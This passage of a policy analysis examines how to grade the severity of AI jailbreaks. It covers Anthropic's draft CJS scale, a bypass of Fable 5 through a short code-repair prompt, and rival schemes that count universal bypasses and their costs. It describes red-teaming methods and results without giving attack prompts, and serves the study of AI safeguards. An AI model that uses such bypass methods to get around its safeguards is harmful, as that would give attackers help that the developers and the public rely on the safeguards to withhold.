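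A plain sum also makes the strong assumption that one point is worth the same on every axis. When a confidential technique becomes public, the number of people who can use it may grow from five to many thousands, while one more point for breadth might mean only that the technique works on a few more kinds of flaw. *CyberDualEval* describes its score as ordinal, meaning that the levels are ordered but the distances between them need not be equal. An order is not enough to justify adding scores from several axes, because the distances affect the total.

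For example, a bypass might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes. It produces an expert-level exploit for a single vulnerability, it takes great skill to use, and a trusted researcher is keeping it secret. Another bypass might score 1 on all four axes. Both total 4, so they get the same provisional level. They may deserve the same urgency today, but the first would be much more worrying if it leaked.

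#### What the zero rule prevents

On a logarithmic axis, a score of 0 means that the underlying quantity is at its lowest step, not that it is zero. Since the logarithm of one is zero, a quantity at that step multiplies the rest by one. This works well enough for breadth, because the other scores should still count when a technique works on only one vulnerability.

Adding up scores does not work for capability gain. If a bypass gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, it adds no harm however many people use it. But without a special rule, its scores on the other axes would still add up. Anthropic's example of a harmless case is an SQL injection exercise of the sort found in common tutorials, which Mitchell reports as CJS-0. A prompt that unlocked such exercises could be public, work every time and apply to many websites, so it would score high on three axes. The zero rule stops the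 calculation before those scores count.

The rule matters particularly for a model like Fable 5, whose wide safety margin makes minor bypasses common. If minor bypasses could reach a medium or high level just by being easy and well known, the serious cases would be hard to find among them.

The drawback is a sharp jump between a capability gain of 0 and one of 1. Suppose that all four axes run from 0 to 4, which the text confirms only for capability gain, and that a bypass gets full marks for breadth, ease and discoverability. It is rated CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but its total is 13 out of a possible 16 if the gain is 1. The difference between "no help" and "slight help" can move a bypass most of the way up the scale, while any other one-point change alters the total by only one. That difference is also hard to measure, because it depends on which tools the grader compares the model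 with and how thoroughly anyone has tested them.

### A floor without a ceiling

Graders can raise the provisional level if they think the calculation underestimates a bypass, but they can't lower it. Even if the rubric underestimated and overestimated severity equally often, the final levels would be too high on average, because graders would correct only the underestimates.

There are good reasons to accept this. A rule against lowering the level removes an obvious way for a developer to play down a bypass. Underestimating a bypass that leads to an attack on a hospital is also worse than spending a weekend on one that turns out to be harmless. But overestimates harm people outside the company. If a high grade leads a developer to tighten its classifiers, they will block more of security teams' ordinary work.

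Because the rule prevents anyone from lowering the total once it exists, anyone who wants a low grade has to argue for low scores on the individual axes. Capability gain is the best axis to contest, because a 0 there ends the scoring. A developer that runs the comparison with other models itself would therefore have great influence over the result, even though it cannot lower the final level.

In the draft, Anthropic writes that scoring stops at CJS-0 when capability gain is 0, and that a grader may raise the level that comes out of the sum. It does not say whether a grader may also raise a CJS-0, which is assigned without calculating the sum. If not, these bypasses stay at CJS-0 even when a reason for raising the level would otherwise apply.

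The floor only prevents a grader from assigning a level below the calculated one in a given assessment. A level can still fall over time, because a new assessment may use a new baseline.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the effect of time with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a tool that many Java programs use to record their activity. Researchers discovered the flaw in December 2021. Beraud (2024) writes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10.

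The draft's appendix describes three hypothetical cases in which a bypass gets a model to find Log4Shell. The first two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The bypass would therefore have given an attacker something very valuable, so it gets a more severe grade. The third case is set today, when the vulnerability is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the bypass is graded CJS-0. Anthropic stresses that the model did the same thing in each case and that only the baseline changed.

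The 2021 cases also show why the draft needs some discretion. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, because it works on a single vulnerability. If it also took a lot of skilled prompting and nobody else knew about it, almost all of its points would come from capability gain, and the total might be modest. Yet its output would have opened an enormous number of unpatched systems to attack. This closely matches Anthropic's first reason for raising a level, which is a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

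The same Log4j flaw scores 10 on CVSS and 0 on CJS because the two scales measure different things. CVSS measures how bad a vulnerability is for a system that has it, and a server still running the old version of Log4j is in as much danger as ever. CJS measures how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities. An attacker can now find that server with a free scanner, and so gains nothing from tricking Fable 5 into helping.

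For the same reason, a CJS level means little without a date. CVSS groups stable and changing qualities separately, but Anthropic's draft combines them in one total, which includes changeable factors such as the baseline and how widely known the technique is. A reader who sees "CJS-2" can't tell which factors contributed to it unless the grader also publishes the four axis scores and the assessment date. Different graders may also disagree on the baseline.

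### The Amazon finding on the scale

Anthropic wrote the draft in response to the June dispute, so the dispute is a natural test for it. The scoring below applies the draft's rules to what is publicly known about Amazon's finding. It is not an official grade from Anthropic or the government.

The scale scores capability gain first, and a gain of 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0. Anthropic says weaker models could reproduce the outputs in Amazon's report. If that account is correct and complete, the capability gain is 0 and the finding is graded CJS-0, even though it led to two models being taken off the market.

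The remaining axes matter only if someone rejects that 0, but they show how much depends on it.

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models matched the reported outputs | 0 on Anthropic's evidence |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws in both old and new code, but only for finding, repairing and testing them | Above 0, perhaps low or medium |
| Ease of weaponization | A short, ordinary request was enough, but turning the output into test scripts took several manual steps | High for prompting, lower if the remaining work counts |
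| Discoverability | Amazon reported the technique privately, but it was easy to find and the press soon published it | Disputable on 11 June, full marks a few days later |

The breadth score depends on whether the grader counts targets or the tasks in an attack. The request could be used on almost any code, which suggests many targets. But the public accounts do not describe the technique helping with ransomware, moving through a network or stealing data, so if the grader counts tasks, it covers only a small part of what an attacker needs to do.

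The draft's criteria for discoverability conflict in this case, and the draft does not say which takes priority. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0, and Amazon told only Anthropic and the government. But a technique that is very easy to find gets full marks, and Amazon's researchers found this one within two days of the public launch. Lyons (2026), in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, described it on 15 June as a simple three-word prompt. Millions of programmers might type those words without intending to get around a safeguard. Full marks seem more reasonable, even for the days before the press coverage, because keeping a technique secret does little good when others will stumble on it.

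If a grader gave the finding a capability gain of 1, it would therefore keep that point and add a high score for ease, the maximum score for discoverability and some credit for breadth. Nobody can determine the exact level without the cut-offs, but it would be well above the bottom of the range. Anthropic's new classifier would later have reduced the score for ease.

### Which input a government official could dispute

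An official who wanted a higher grade would have to start with capability gain, and the draft offers several ways to argue about it.

The most promising argument for a higher score rests on the difference between a technique and its outputs. Anthropic compared models only on the outputs in Amazon's report, but the draft defines capability gain as how far "the technique" takes an attacker. An official could therefore insist that the score reflect what "fix this code" does with harder, undiscovered flaws. If Fable 5 repaired some that weaker models miss, the capability gain might be well above 0, and everything Anthropic said about the original examples would still be true.

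An official could also object that Anthropic gave no success rates for its comparison, so the two models may differ in reliability. For example, Fable 5 might have written the exploit demonstration on the first try, while Haiku 4.5 managed it once in fifty tries and an expert had to recognise the good one. The draft lowers the capability gain when an expert has to sort through the outputs, so the official could reasonably count a large difference in reliability as a gain. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the rates.

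An official might also object to including other advanced models in the baseline. That would be an objection to the scale itself, and it would be hard to defend on the draft's own terms because Anthropic's June outline explicitly included other widely available models.

Finally, the official could accept the score of 0 and ask for a higher level anyway. Repairing code is a fundamental capability, so the case resembles Anthropic's example of a bypass that cannot be fixed quickly. The five other companies that reportedly contacted officials might also have found techniques that can be combined with Amazon's. The draft does not make clear whether such reasons can raise a finding above CJS-0. If they can, almost any harmless bypass that relies on ordinary coding ability could qualify for a higher level, and the zero rule would lose much of its purpose.

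The administration's main argument in June was about the power of the model behind the safeguards, but no axis of the scale measures that. The model's power affects the grade only once a technique gives attackers access to it. An official who agrees to use the scale has already accepted Anthropic's view of what makes a bypass serious, and can then dispute only the measurements.

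## Who drafts the frameworks, and under what pressure?

AI companies have so far made most of the choices about which axes severity scales use, and those choices determine much of a bypass's rating before anyone grades it. Anthropic published the CJS draft in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, proposed its own rating system in November. US officials discussed bypass severity with Anthropic in June, and Anthropic says the government gave it feedback. As of early December, no government is publicly known to have adopted either scale.

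### From the Washington talks to a draft

On 18 June, six days after the export controls took effect, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework to assess the severity of security flaws in new models and guide possible government intervention. It cited two anonymous administration officials, one of them a senior White House official. Neither the White House nor Anthropic immediately responded to its request for comment, so the description of a shared project came from those officials.

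Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, and Tom Brown, a co-founder, led the discussions for the company. Politico did not say who led them for the government. Lutnick and Cairncross had joined calls with Brown the weekend before, but those negotiations were over the export controls, and it is unclear whether either official worked on the framework.

According to Politico, the talks were based on two ideas. The first was that no model can be completely immune to bypasses, so at least some officials seem to have stopped demanding safeguards that nobody can get past. The second was that the government should set the rules companies use to measure security risks. Other leading AI companies and national leaders had expressed the same view at the G7 meetings in France that week.

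Politico also listed what the benchmarks might cover: how far a technique bypassed the safeguards, the capabilities it exposed, and the practical consequences. Anthropic's draft has rough counterparts for all three but changes the second substantially. "Capabilities exposed" could mean everything a model can do once its safeguards are bypassed, which is what worried the administration in June. Anthropic's "capability gain" counts only what the bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, so Amazon's finding could look serious when judged by capabilities exposed and still score zero for capability gain.

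Politico was summarising two officials' accounts of an unfinished negotiation, so readers can't rely too heavily on its wording. The officials may have meant a comparison with other models all along. If they didn't, Anthropic's preferred measure replaced theirs within about two weeks, and nobody has published an explanation of how that happened.

CNAS, an outside think tank, was also working on the problem and published a paper on 26 June on how to govern bypass incidents. On 30 June, as the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Anthropic outlined its scale and proposed developing it into an industry consensus. Mitchell was reporting on the full draft by 3 July.

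Fable 5 was already back on the market when Anthropic published the full draft, so it seems unlikely that the company was using the document to bargain for the model's return. But Anthropic had started on the problem while its models were offline, and the Commerce Department could still reimpose the controls. A severity scale would also be an obvious first step toward meeting Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols for future models, although the draft does not mention that commitment.

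### Who contributed to the draft

Anthropic says it worked on the framework with its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Resilient Cyber. In its conclusion, Anthropic says it based the work on its own experience of preventing misuse, "assisted by feedback from our industry partners and the government".

This wording presents Anthropic as the author and everyone else as commenters. It omits which partner asked for which rule, whether anyone objected, and which part of the government sent feedback. CAISI and the NSA are plausible sources because both had tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, but neither is publicly known to have commented on the scale.

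The partners who reviewed the draft had a stake in it. They relied on Anthropic, which wrote the draft, for access to its strongest cyber-capable models. Many of them do defensive security work and would benefit from a scale that treats routine vulnerability repair as harmless. They could still have criticized the draft frankly, and companies as large as Google and Microsoft have little reason to fear Anthropic. But their involvement shows only that informed people read the draft.

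Anthropic invited criticism from academia, civil society and governments as well as industry. It also opened a programme for submitting possible cyber bypasses of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security problems to companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, attributes this programme to outside pressure. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since the programme appeared within days after the controls were lifted.

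### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum had handled bypasses before, but mainly as information to pass between companies. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of what the agreement covers. Sharing this information creates a practical need for a common scale, because a company warned about a technique has to decide how urgently to respond, and its idea of "serious" may not match the sender's.

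The Forum had also written a good deal about thresholds and reporting. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a 2025 brief on reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations, a February 2026 report on managing advanced cyber risks and a May 2026 brief on incident reporting and response, but nothing on grading bypasses up to the end of July. Anthropic's draft came first, by at least one month and probably four.

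The Forum's rating system reached the press on 10 November. The headline of *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) calls it "CVSS-style" and says it grades capability gains, scope, and how easy a bypass is to deploy. These closely match three of the four CJS axes: capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

The headline does not mention discoverability, possibly just for lack of space. If the Forum did leave that axis out, grades would be steadier and easier for companies to compare across months, but they would no longer show that a bypass had just become available to everyone.

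Moving from Anthropic to the Forum widened the authorship only modestly. Resilient Cyber named four of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft) as involved in the July draft, but not OpenAI or Meta. The Forum's endorsement is useful because it makes competitors more likely to use the same words for the same things, but it is not an independent review of Anthropic's choices.

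The membership also leaves out developers whose models affect the grades. Any widely available model can count towards the baseline, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K2.7, but no Chinese developer belonged to the Forum in June. A company that never agreed to the scale can therefore release a strong model with weak safeguards and lower the capability gain from bypassing other companies' safeguards.

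Another industry group may soon begin drafting standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning an AI safety standards body "without government oversight" and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had discussed such a body privately before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Neither report says the body would grade bypasses, though a severity scale would fit naturally into testing standards. In June, by contrast, Politico reported that leading AI companies wanted the government to lay out the rules.

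### What the drafters stood to gain or lose

People involved in drafting the frameworks have stated some of their aims. Their other motives are inferred from their position, which is weaker evidence because a party can benefit from a rule without having pushed for it.

| Party | Documented position | Inferred motive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It argued on 12 June that the government's standard would halt new launches across the industry | A scale that starts from capability gain would make another shutdown like June's harder to justify |
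| Amazon | It invested in Anthropic, reported the bypass and later worked on the draft as a partner | A low grade protects its investment, while a high one vindicates its warning |
| Other developers | Some told governments at the G7 that they wanted official rules for measuring security risks | They want protection from a sudden order against their own models |
| US officials | They told Politico that the framework would guide possible intervention | They need a threshold they can defend, but a public one would limit their discretion |

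Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as superhuman and too dangerous to release to the general public. This also made it harder for the company to argue in June that a way around Fable 5's safeguards was minor. The CJS scale resolves this tension by grading the harm of a particular bypass separately from the power of the model. Anthropic can therefore keep calling the model dangerous while giving a low grade to a technique that reaches only the model's ordinary abilities. These positions are compatible, and Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in people seeing that they are.

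Some of Anthropic's incentives work against low grades. If it gave a bypass a low grade and criminals then used that bypass against a hospital, officials and reporters would quickly cite the published grade against the company. That risk discourages it from underestimating bypasses that attackers are likely to use soon. The risk has much less effect on borderline cases, because nobody may ever learn that a grade was wrong.

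Amazon's interests are the hardest to determine. It has invested in Anthropic and warned the government about Anthropic's model. It also belongs to both Glasswing and the Forum, so it had an opportunity to comment at each stage. Its explicit agreement would be strong evidence for the CJS scale, because Amazon's own finding scores zero on that scale under Anthropic's account of the facts. But partnership does not imply agreement, and Amazon has not publicly said how it would grade that finding.

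Other developers had good reason to expect the same treatment as Anthropic once their models reached Mythos's level. They had also seen one company's report about another's product lead to an order. A common scale gives developers some protection against such reports, because a competitor making an alarming phone call would have to provide evidence on each axis.

Developers also have a less obvious interest in the choice of baseline. The first to reach a new level of hacking skill has no comparable model to point to, so a bypass of its safeguards can show a very large capability gain. By the time others catch up, similar abilities may be widely available, and the same bypass would score lower. Companies that usually release second might therefore favour this measure more than the leader does. In June, Anthropic was both the leader and the main advocate of the comparison, so self-interest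 can't entirely explain its position.

The officials' need for a threshold is fairly well documented. Politico wrote that the technology had advanced faster than the government's ability to define and assess such disputes. An agreed grade would have been easier to defend than the June order, whose legal basis was disputed and whose justifications varied. Congress, the courts and the companies could also have used the grade to tell when an order was unjustified, which officials may have found less attractive.

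### How much of this is joint

"Joint" could mean that officials helped write a text, commented on it, endorsed it or agreed to act on it. For bypass severity, the public evidence shows only that officials took part in discussions and commented.

| Text or process | What it concerns | Publicly known part of the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with Anthropic, June | How severe a bypass is | Two anonymous officials described a shared framework |
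| CJS draft, July | How severe a cyber bypass is | Anthropic credits feedback from "the government" |
| White House evaluation framework, August | What a model can do | The White House announced it but did not publish it |
| Joint Commitment, October | The responsibilities of frontier developers | The White House released it together with some of the companies |
| Forum proposal, November | How severe a bypass is | The headline credits the Forum alone |

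In early July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models' capabilities. By mid-August, the White House had announced a framework for evaluating those capabilities and decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

The two sides have therefore been building separate measures that match their positions in June. The administration can now measure how powerful a model is, while Anthropic and the Forum have produced scales for what a bypass adds. A model could score high enough on the government's tests to count as dangerous even if its developer gave every known bypass a low grade. Neither measure includes guidance for officials in that situation, which is roughly the one that led to the June order.

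The October document is an example of more formal cooperation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a voluntary text that the White House and leading AI companies released together. The government has publicly endorsed this text, but not the CJS draft. Londono regards it as in many ways a positive step, but also describes it as charting a path towards self-regulation, so a government can endorse a document and still leave the companies to work out the standard.

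Anthropic calls its framework a proposal and an early draft, and does not claim official approval for it. The framework is meant to help developers and governments speak "in consistent terms" about risk. Politico's sources described a more ambitious framework that would also guide intervention. Both uses require developers and governments to understand the grades, but using them to trigger intervention would also require the government to commit itself in advance.

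### Did the regulated party write its own yardstick?

Critics are right that AI developers are helping to write the scales that would grade bypasses of their own models. Anthropic wrote the CJS draft, and the Forum's members are the companies whose models the scales would cover. It is harder to establish whether this has distorted the scales.

The order of events counts against Anthropic. It defended itself by comparing Fable 5 with other models, and three weeks later the same comparison was the first step of its grading scale. Anthropic had turned its argument in an ongoing dispute into a general rule, and that rule gives the disputed case the lowest possible grade.

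However, people with less at stake also supported the argument. The security professionals who signed Stamos's open letter made a similar comparison, and many practitioners would find it odd to treat help as dangerous when it is freely available elsewhere. Some of Anthropic's other rules, such as the ban on lowering a calculated level, work against its interests, so the company does not appear to have designed the scale only to produce low grades.

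The bigger problem is how developers use such scales. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. He and his co-authors write that even with these connections, FAR.AI has had uneven experiences with reporting bypasses. Developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave and his co-authors also criticise developers for grading reports by opaque rubrics when they have reason to play down the results.

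FAR.AI has its own interests, since stronger external standards would give outside testers more influence and probably more work. But its complaint is specific, and developers themselves ask FAR.AI for help. Publishing a rubric partly answers the complaint, because a researcher who receives a low grade can now ask which axis was responsible. However, the CJS draft contains no commitment that Anthropic will publish its scores, let the person who reported the bypass appeal, or ask anyone outside to check the result.

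According to Gleave et al., OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report a bypass. The Forum has proposed a scale for grading bypasses, but by that account four of its six members give outside researchers no clear way to report one.

#### The reply that only developers have the data

Defenders of company-written scales can argue that nobody else knows enough to write or apply one. Developers hold the logs that might show whether other users have tried a technique. They can also test the technique thousands of times without getting their accounts banned, compare the results with those of a model that has no safeguards, and check whether it combines with other findings that researchers have reported in confidence. Officials and academics usually have none of this information or access.

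The reply is strongest for evidence about actual use and weaker for several things that the scales measure. In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the models' safeguards by this cost, and FAR.AI published a minimum standard alongside it. Cost overlaps substantially with ease of weaponization, although the latter concerns human effort, and outsiders measured cost without the developers' logs.

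Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security. This caveat is reasonable, because an outside test of how much a bypass costs doesn't show how quickly the developer would have noticed the attacker and closed the account. But it does show that some parts of a grade don't require developers' private data.

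Outsiders can also measure much of the capability gain. Once they have the technique and the prompts, they can give the same tasks to other public models and count the successes. In the Amazon case, they mostly lacked the research paper. Government testers such as CAISI have even better access.

Another problem with the reply is that applying a scale may require a developer's data, but deciding what the scale should count does not. Nobody needs Anthropic's logs to decide whether help for thousands of beginners should matter as much as help for a few experts, or whether a very capable model should have a stricter threshold. These are judgements about which risks the public should bear, and developers have no special authority to make them.

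*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a handful of developers write their own standards with almost no oversight. Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI, much as US authorities already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would then verify the safeguards. Developers would no longer choose the criteria, though they would still supply most of the information.

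The proposed levels would apply to models and would not replace a scale for bypasses, since a model in the highest hazard class can have a trivial bypass. But the same division of labour could work for bypasses, with a public body setting the axes and baseline and the developer providing test results.

Officials would also have conflicts of interest. The administration that would have graded Amazon's finding was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The administration's capability framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it for bias as they can Anthropic's draft. Secrecy may be justified, since developers could train their models to do well on tests they had seen, but it means that having the government write a scale would not automatically make it more trustworthy.

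Software security partly solves the problem of suppliers grading their own flaws, because others can also publish a score, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology did for Log4Shell. No public body is known to publish grades for safeguard bypasses. Anthropic therefore relied on its own definition of "critical" and its own assessment of the evidence when it stated in September that it had found no critical bypass.

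## How far can a severity score be trusted?

Officials can rely on a published grade only if another grader would have given a similar one and if higher grades correspond to greater harm. Anthropic's draft contains no evidence on either point for the CJS scale. Researchers have studied agreement between graders for CVSS, the software-flaw scale that Anthropic cites as its precedent, and found that graders agree less than readers would expect from scores given to a decimal place.

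### Would two graders agree?

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four real flaws each from short written descriptions. They focused on three of the eight metrics in the version 3.1 Base score and measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones.

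| Question for the scorer | Flaw | How the answers split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over the network or from the local machine? | Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| The same | Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Does a victim have to take part? | A website that stores an attacker's code and runs it for every visitor | 58% yes | 0.02 |
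| Does the damage reach beyond the vulnerable component? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes each time | 0.04 to 0.08 |

One participant said of the last question that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses".

Individual scorers were also inconsistent over time. When 59 participants rescored two of the same flaws nine months later, 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 changed level, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The nearly even split suggests noise, since scorers who had become stricter would have moved mostly one way.

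These figures probably overstate the disagreement on a typical CVSS score, because the researchers chose metrics that experienced users had already described as troublesome. But Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, who picked most of the vulnerabilities at random. In that study, 38% of ratings gave a different severity level from the US National Vulnerability Database.

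In the 2023 study, more experienced scorers did no better, but those who consulted the official documentation while scoring did. About 30% of participants had never read it. The result for documentation is mildly encouraging for anyone designing a new scale, since writing clear instructions is easier than finding experienced graders.

Anthropic's draft reports no comparable exercise in which several people independently grade the same bypass. FAR.AI ran a related check for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), in which five members of its own testing team labelled 600 answers from AI models as successful bypasses or not. Two people independently labelled 120 of the answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, which is high on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the labellers were colleagues who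 had the same written instructions and had compared notes on ten practice cases beforehand. They were also deciding only whether a bypass had worked, which is much easier than deciding how serious it was.

A CJS grader scores a bypass on four axes. If two graders agreed on each axis 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would give the same four scores about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Their totals might still match when their scores differ. But if they disagree over whether capability gain is 0 or 1, the other axes count for one grader and not for the other, and each grader may then raise the level at their own discretion.

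People who grade bypasses may also have more at stake than the survey participants, who had nothing obvious to gain from a high or low score. Even so, one participant admitted choosing a value arbitrarily to force the low score that seemed right. A developer grading a bypass of its own model would be more tempted to do this.

A rough scale can still be useful. About three quarters of the participants found CVSS useful despite its faults, and Resilient Cyber argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard way to set priorities. A company with thousands of flaws to repair can tolerate many grades that are off by one level, because the errors partly cancel out and the worst flaws still tend to rank near the top. But a government deciding whether to withdraw one model has only one grade, and an error of one level could change its decision.

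### What other schemes measure

Three other schemes put numbers on bypasses, and they rely more on counting than on judgement:

- 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores techniques with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*.
- MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, has a draft benchmark that Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate Security*.
- FAR.AI ranks models on its leaderboard by the cost of breaking them.

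| Scheme | What it grades | What it mainly measures | Does it measure capability gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | One bypass | Help beyond existing tools, and how easily it could spread | Yes |
| JEF | One technique | How many models and subjects it works on, and the quality of the output | No |
| MLCommons | One model | The fall in safe answers under attack | No |
| FAR.AI | One model | The cost of finding a universal bypass | No |

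#### 0DIN: how widely a technique works

JEF combines four fractions into a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 V + 0.15 M + 0.3 R + 0.3 F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, and M is the share of tested models it breaks. R is the share of subjects on which the technique works, or 0 if nobody can adapt it to a new subject. F is the average quality of the output. 0DIN has five standard tests: two on illegal drugs, one on a nerve agent, one on anthrax, and one on copying the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book word for word.

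Two people who ran the same tests should get nearly the same JEF score, but that score may not track harm. A technique that gets every tested model to recite Harry Potter perfectly, but does nothing else, would score 7.0. A technique that gets complete nerve agent instructions out of one model, but works on no other subject and on none of the other 14 models or five vendors, would score about 3.5. Every subject also counts equally towards R, so breaking the safeguards on copyright and drugs raises it as much as breaking those on nerve agents and anthrax.

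JEF and CJS can also treat the same fact in opposite ways. A technique that works on many companies' models gets a higher JEF score because it exposes more products, but on the CJS scale, the wide availability of the output could lower the capability gain. Both choices are defensible, because 0DIN ranks techniques for an industry, while a CJS grader assesses what one developer's failure added. A reader who saw only the two scores couldn't tell that they treat wide availability differently.

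0DIN's bounty programme requires a technique to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which 0DIN considers too prone to violating their own content policies. This keeps out trivial findings, but it does not measure what an attacker gains from the techniques that qualify.

#### MLCommons: how far safety falls under attack

Goel and colleagues started with 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. They gave them to 39 text models, first as written and then after applying known bypass techniques, and calculated a "Resilience Gap":

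Resilience Gap = share of safe answers normally − share of safe answers under attack

Across all 39 models, the share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Thirty-five models dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-level scale, and six of them dropped two. For chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons, the share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 56.4%.

The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI evaluator judged the answers, and in validation tests it rated 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. Goel and colleagues considered the evaluator too inaccurate for a finished benchmark but stable enough for a draft. MLCommons later published a classification of attacks, which it said was not a benchmark. It listed weak reproducibility among the problems it wanted to solve, since different organisations had been testing different sets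 of attacks.

Goel and colleagues say their grade is not an assessment of risk, because an attacker has to succeed only once. The benchmark gives every technique equal weight, so weak ones dilute the effect of strong ones, whereas a real attacker would drop the techniques that fail.

#### FAR.AI: what a universal bypass costs to find

FAR.AI's leaderboard better reflects an attacker's point of view. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of common bypass techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They tried these on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted a bypass as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one area.

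| Model (July 2026) | Universal bypasses from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-designed ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower bounds because the testers found no bypass whose cost they could measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that all the dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices. The figures also measure the cost of finding a bypass, which falls to almost nothing for the next attacker once someone posts the bypass online.

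The testers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. The two zeros for Fable 5 are good evidence that common techniques no longer work on it, but they provide little information about how it would hold up against a determined attacker with time and money.

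A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards if none of a defined set of widely accessible bypass techniques can reliably get it to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI chose techniques that several developers' defences already stop, so a model that fails has weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the set. Officials can use the standard to identify poor safeguards fairly objectively, but not to grade a particular bypass.

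### Why resistance is different from severity

Resistance is how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, while severity is how much harm a particular bypass makes possible. The expected harm depends on both. Breaking a model that can barely write a working program might cost $5 and give a criminal nothing useful. A bypass of Fable 5 that cost $50,000 to find could be far worse if it gave a criminal access to the model's ability to discover new flaws.

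FAR.AI's costs leave out capability gain. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific, relevant and detailed enough to act on, but did not directly check whether the instructions were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

Timm and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a bypass could make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". More recent work they cite indicates that the effect disappears as models become more capable. If so, graders should not assume that bypassing a frontier model's safeguards makes its answers worse.

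Newer public measures still mostly assess how well models resist bypasses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This gives developers a reason not to block everything. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November, that chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. Neither number indicates how dangerous the resulting answer would be.

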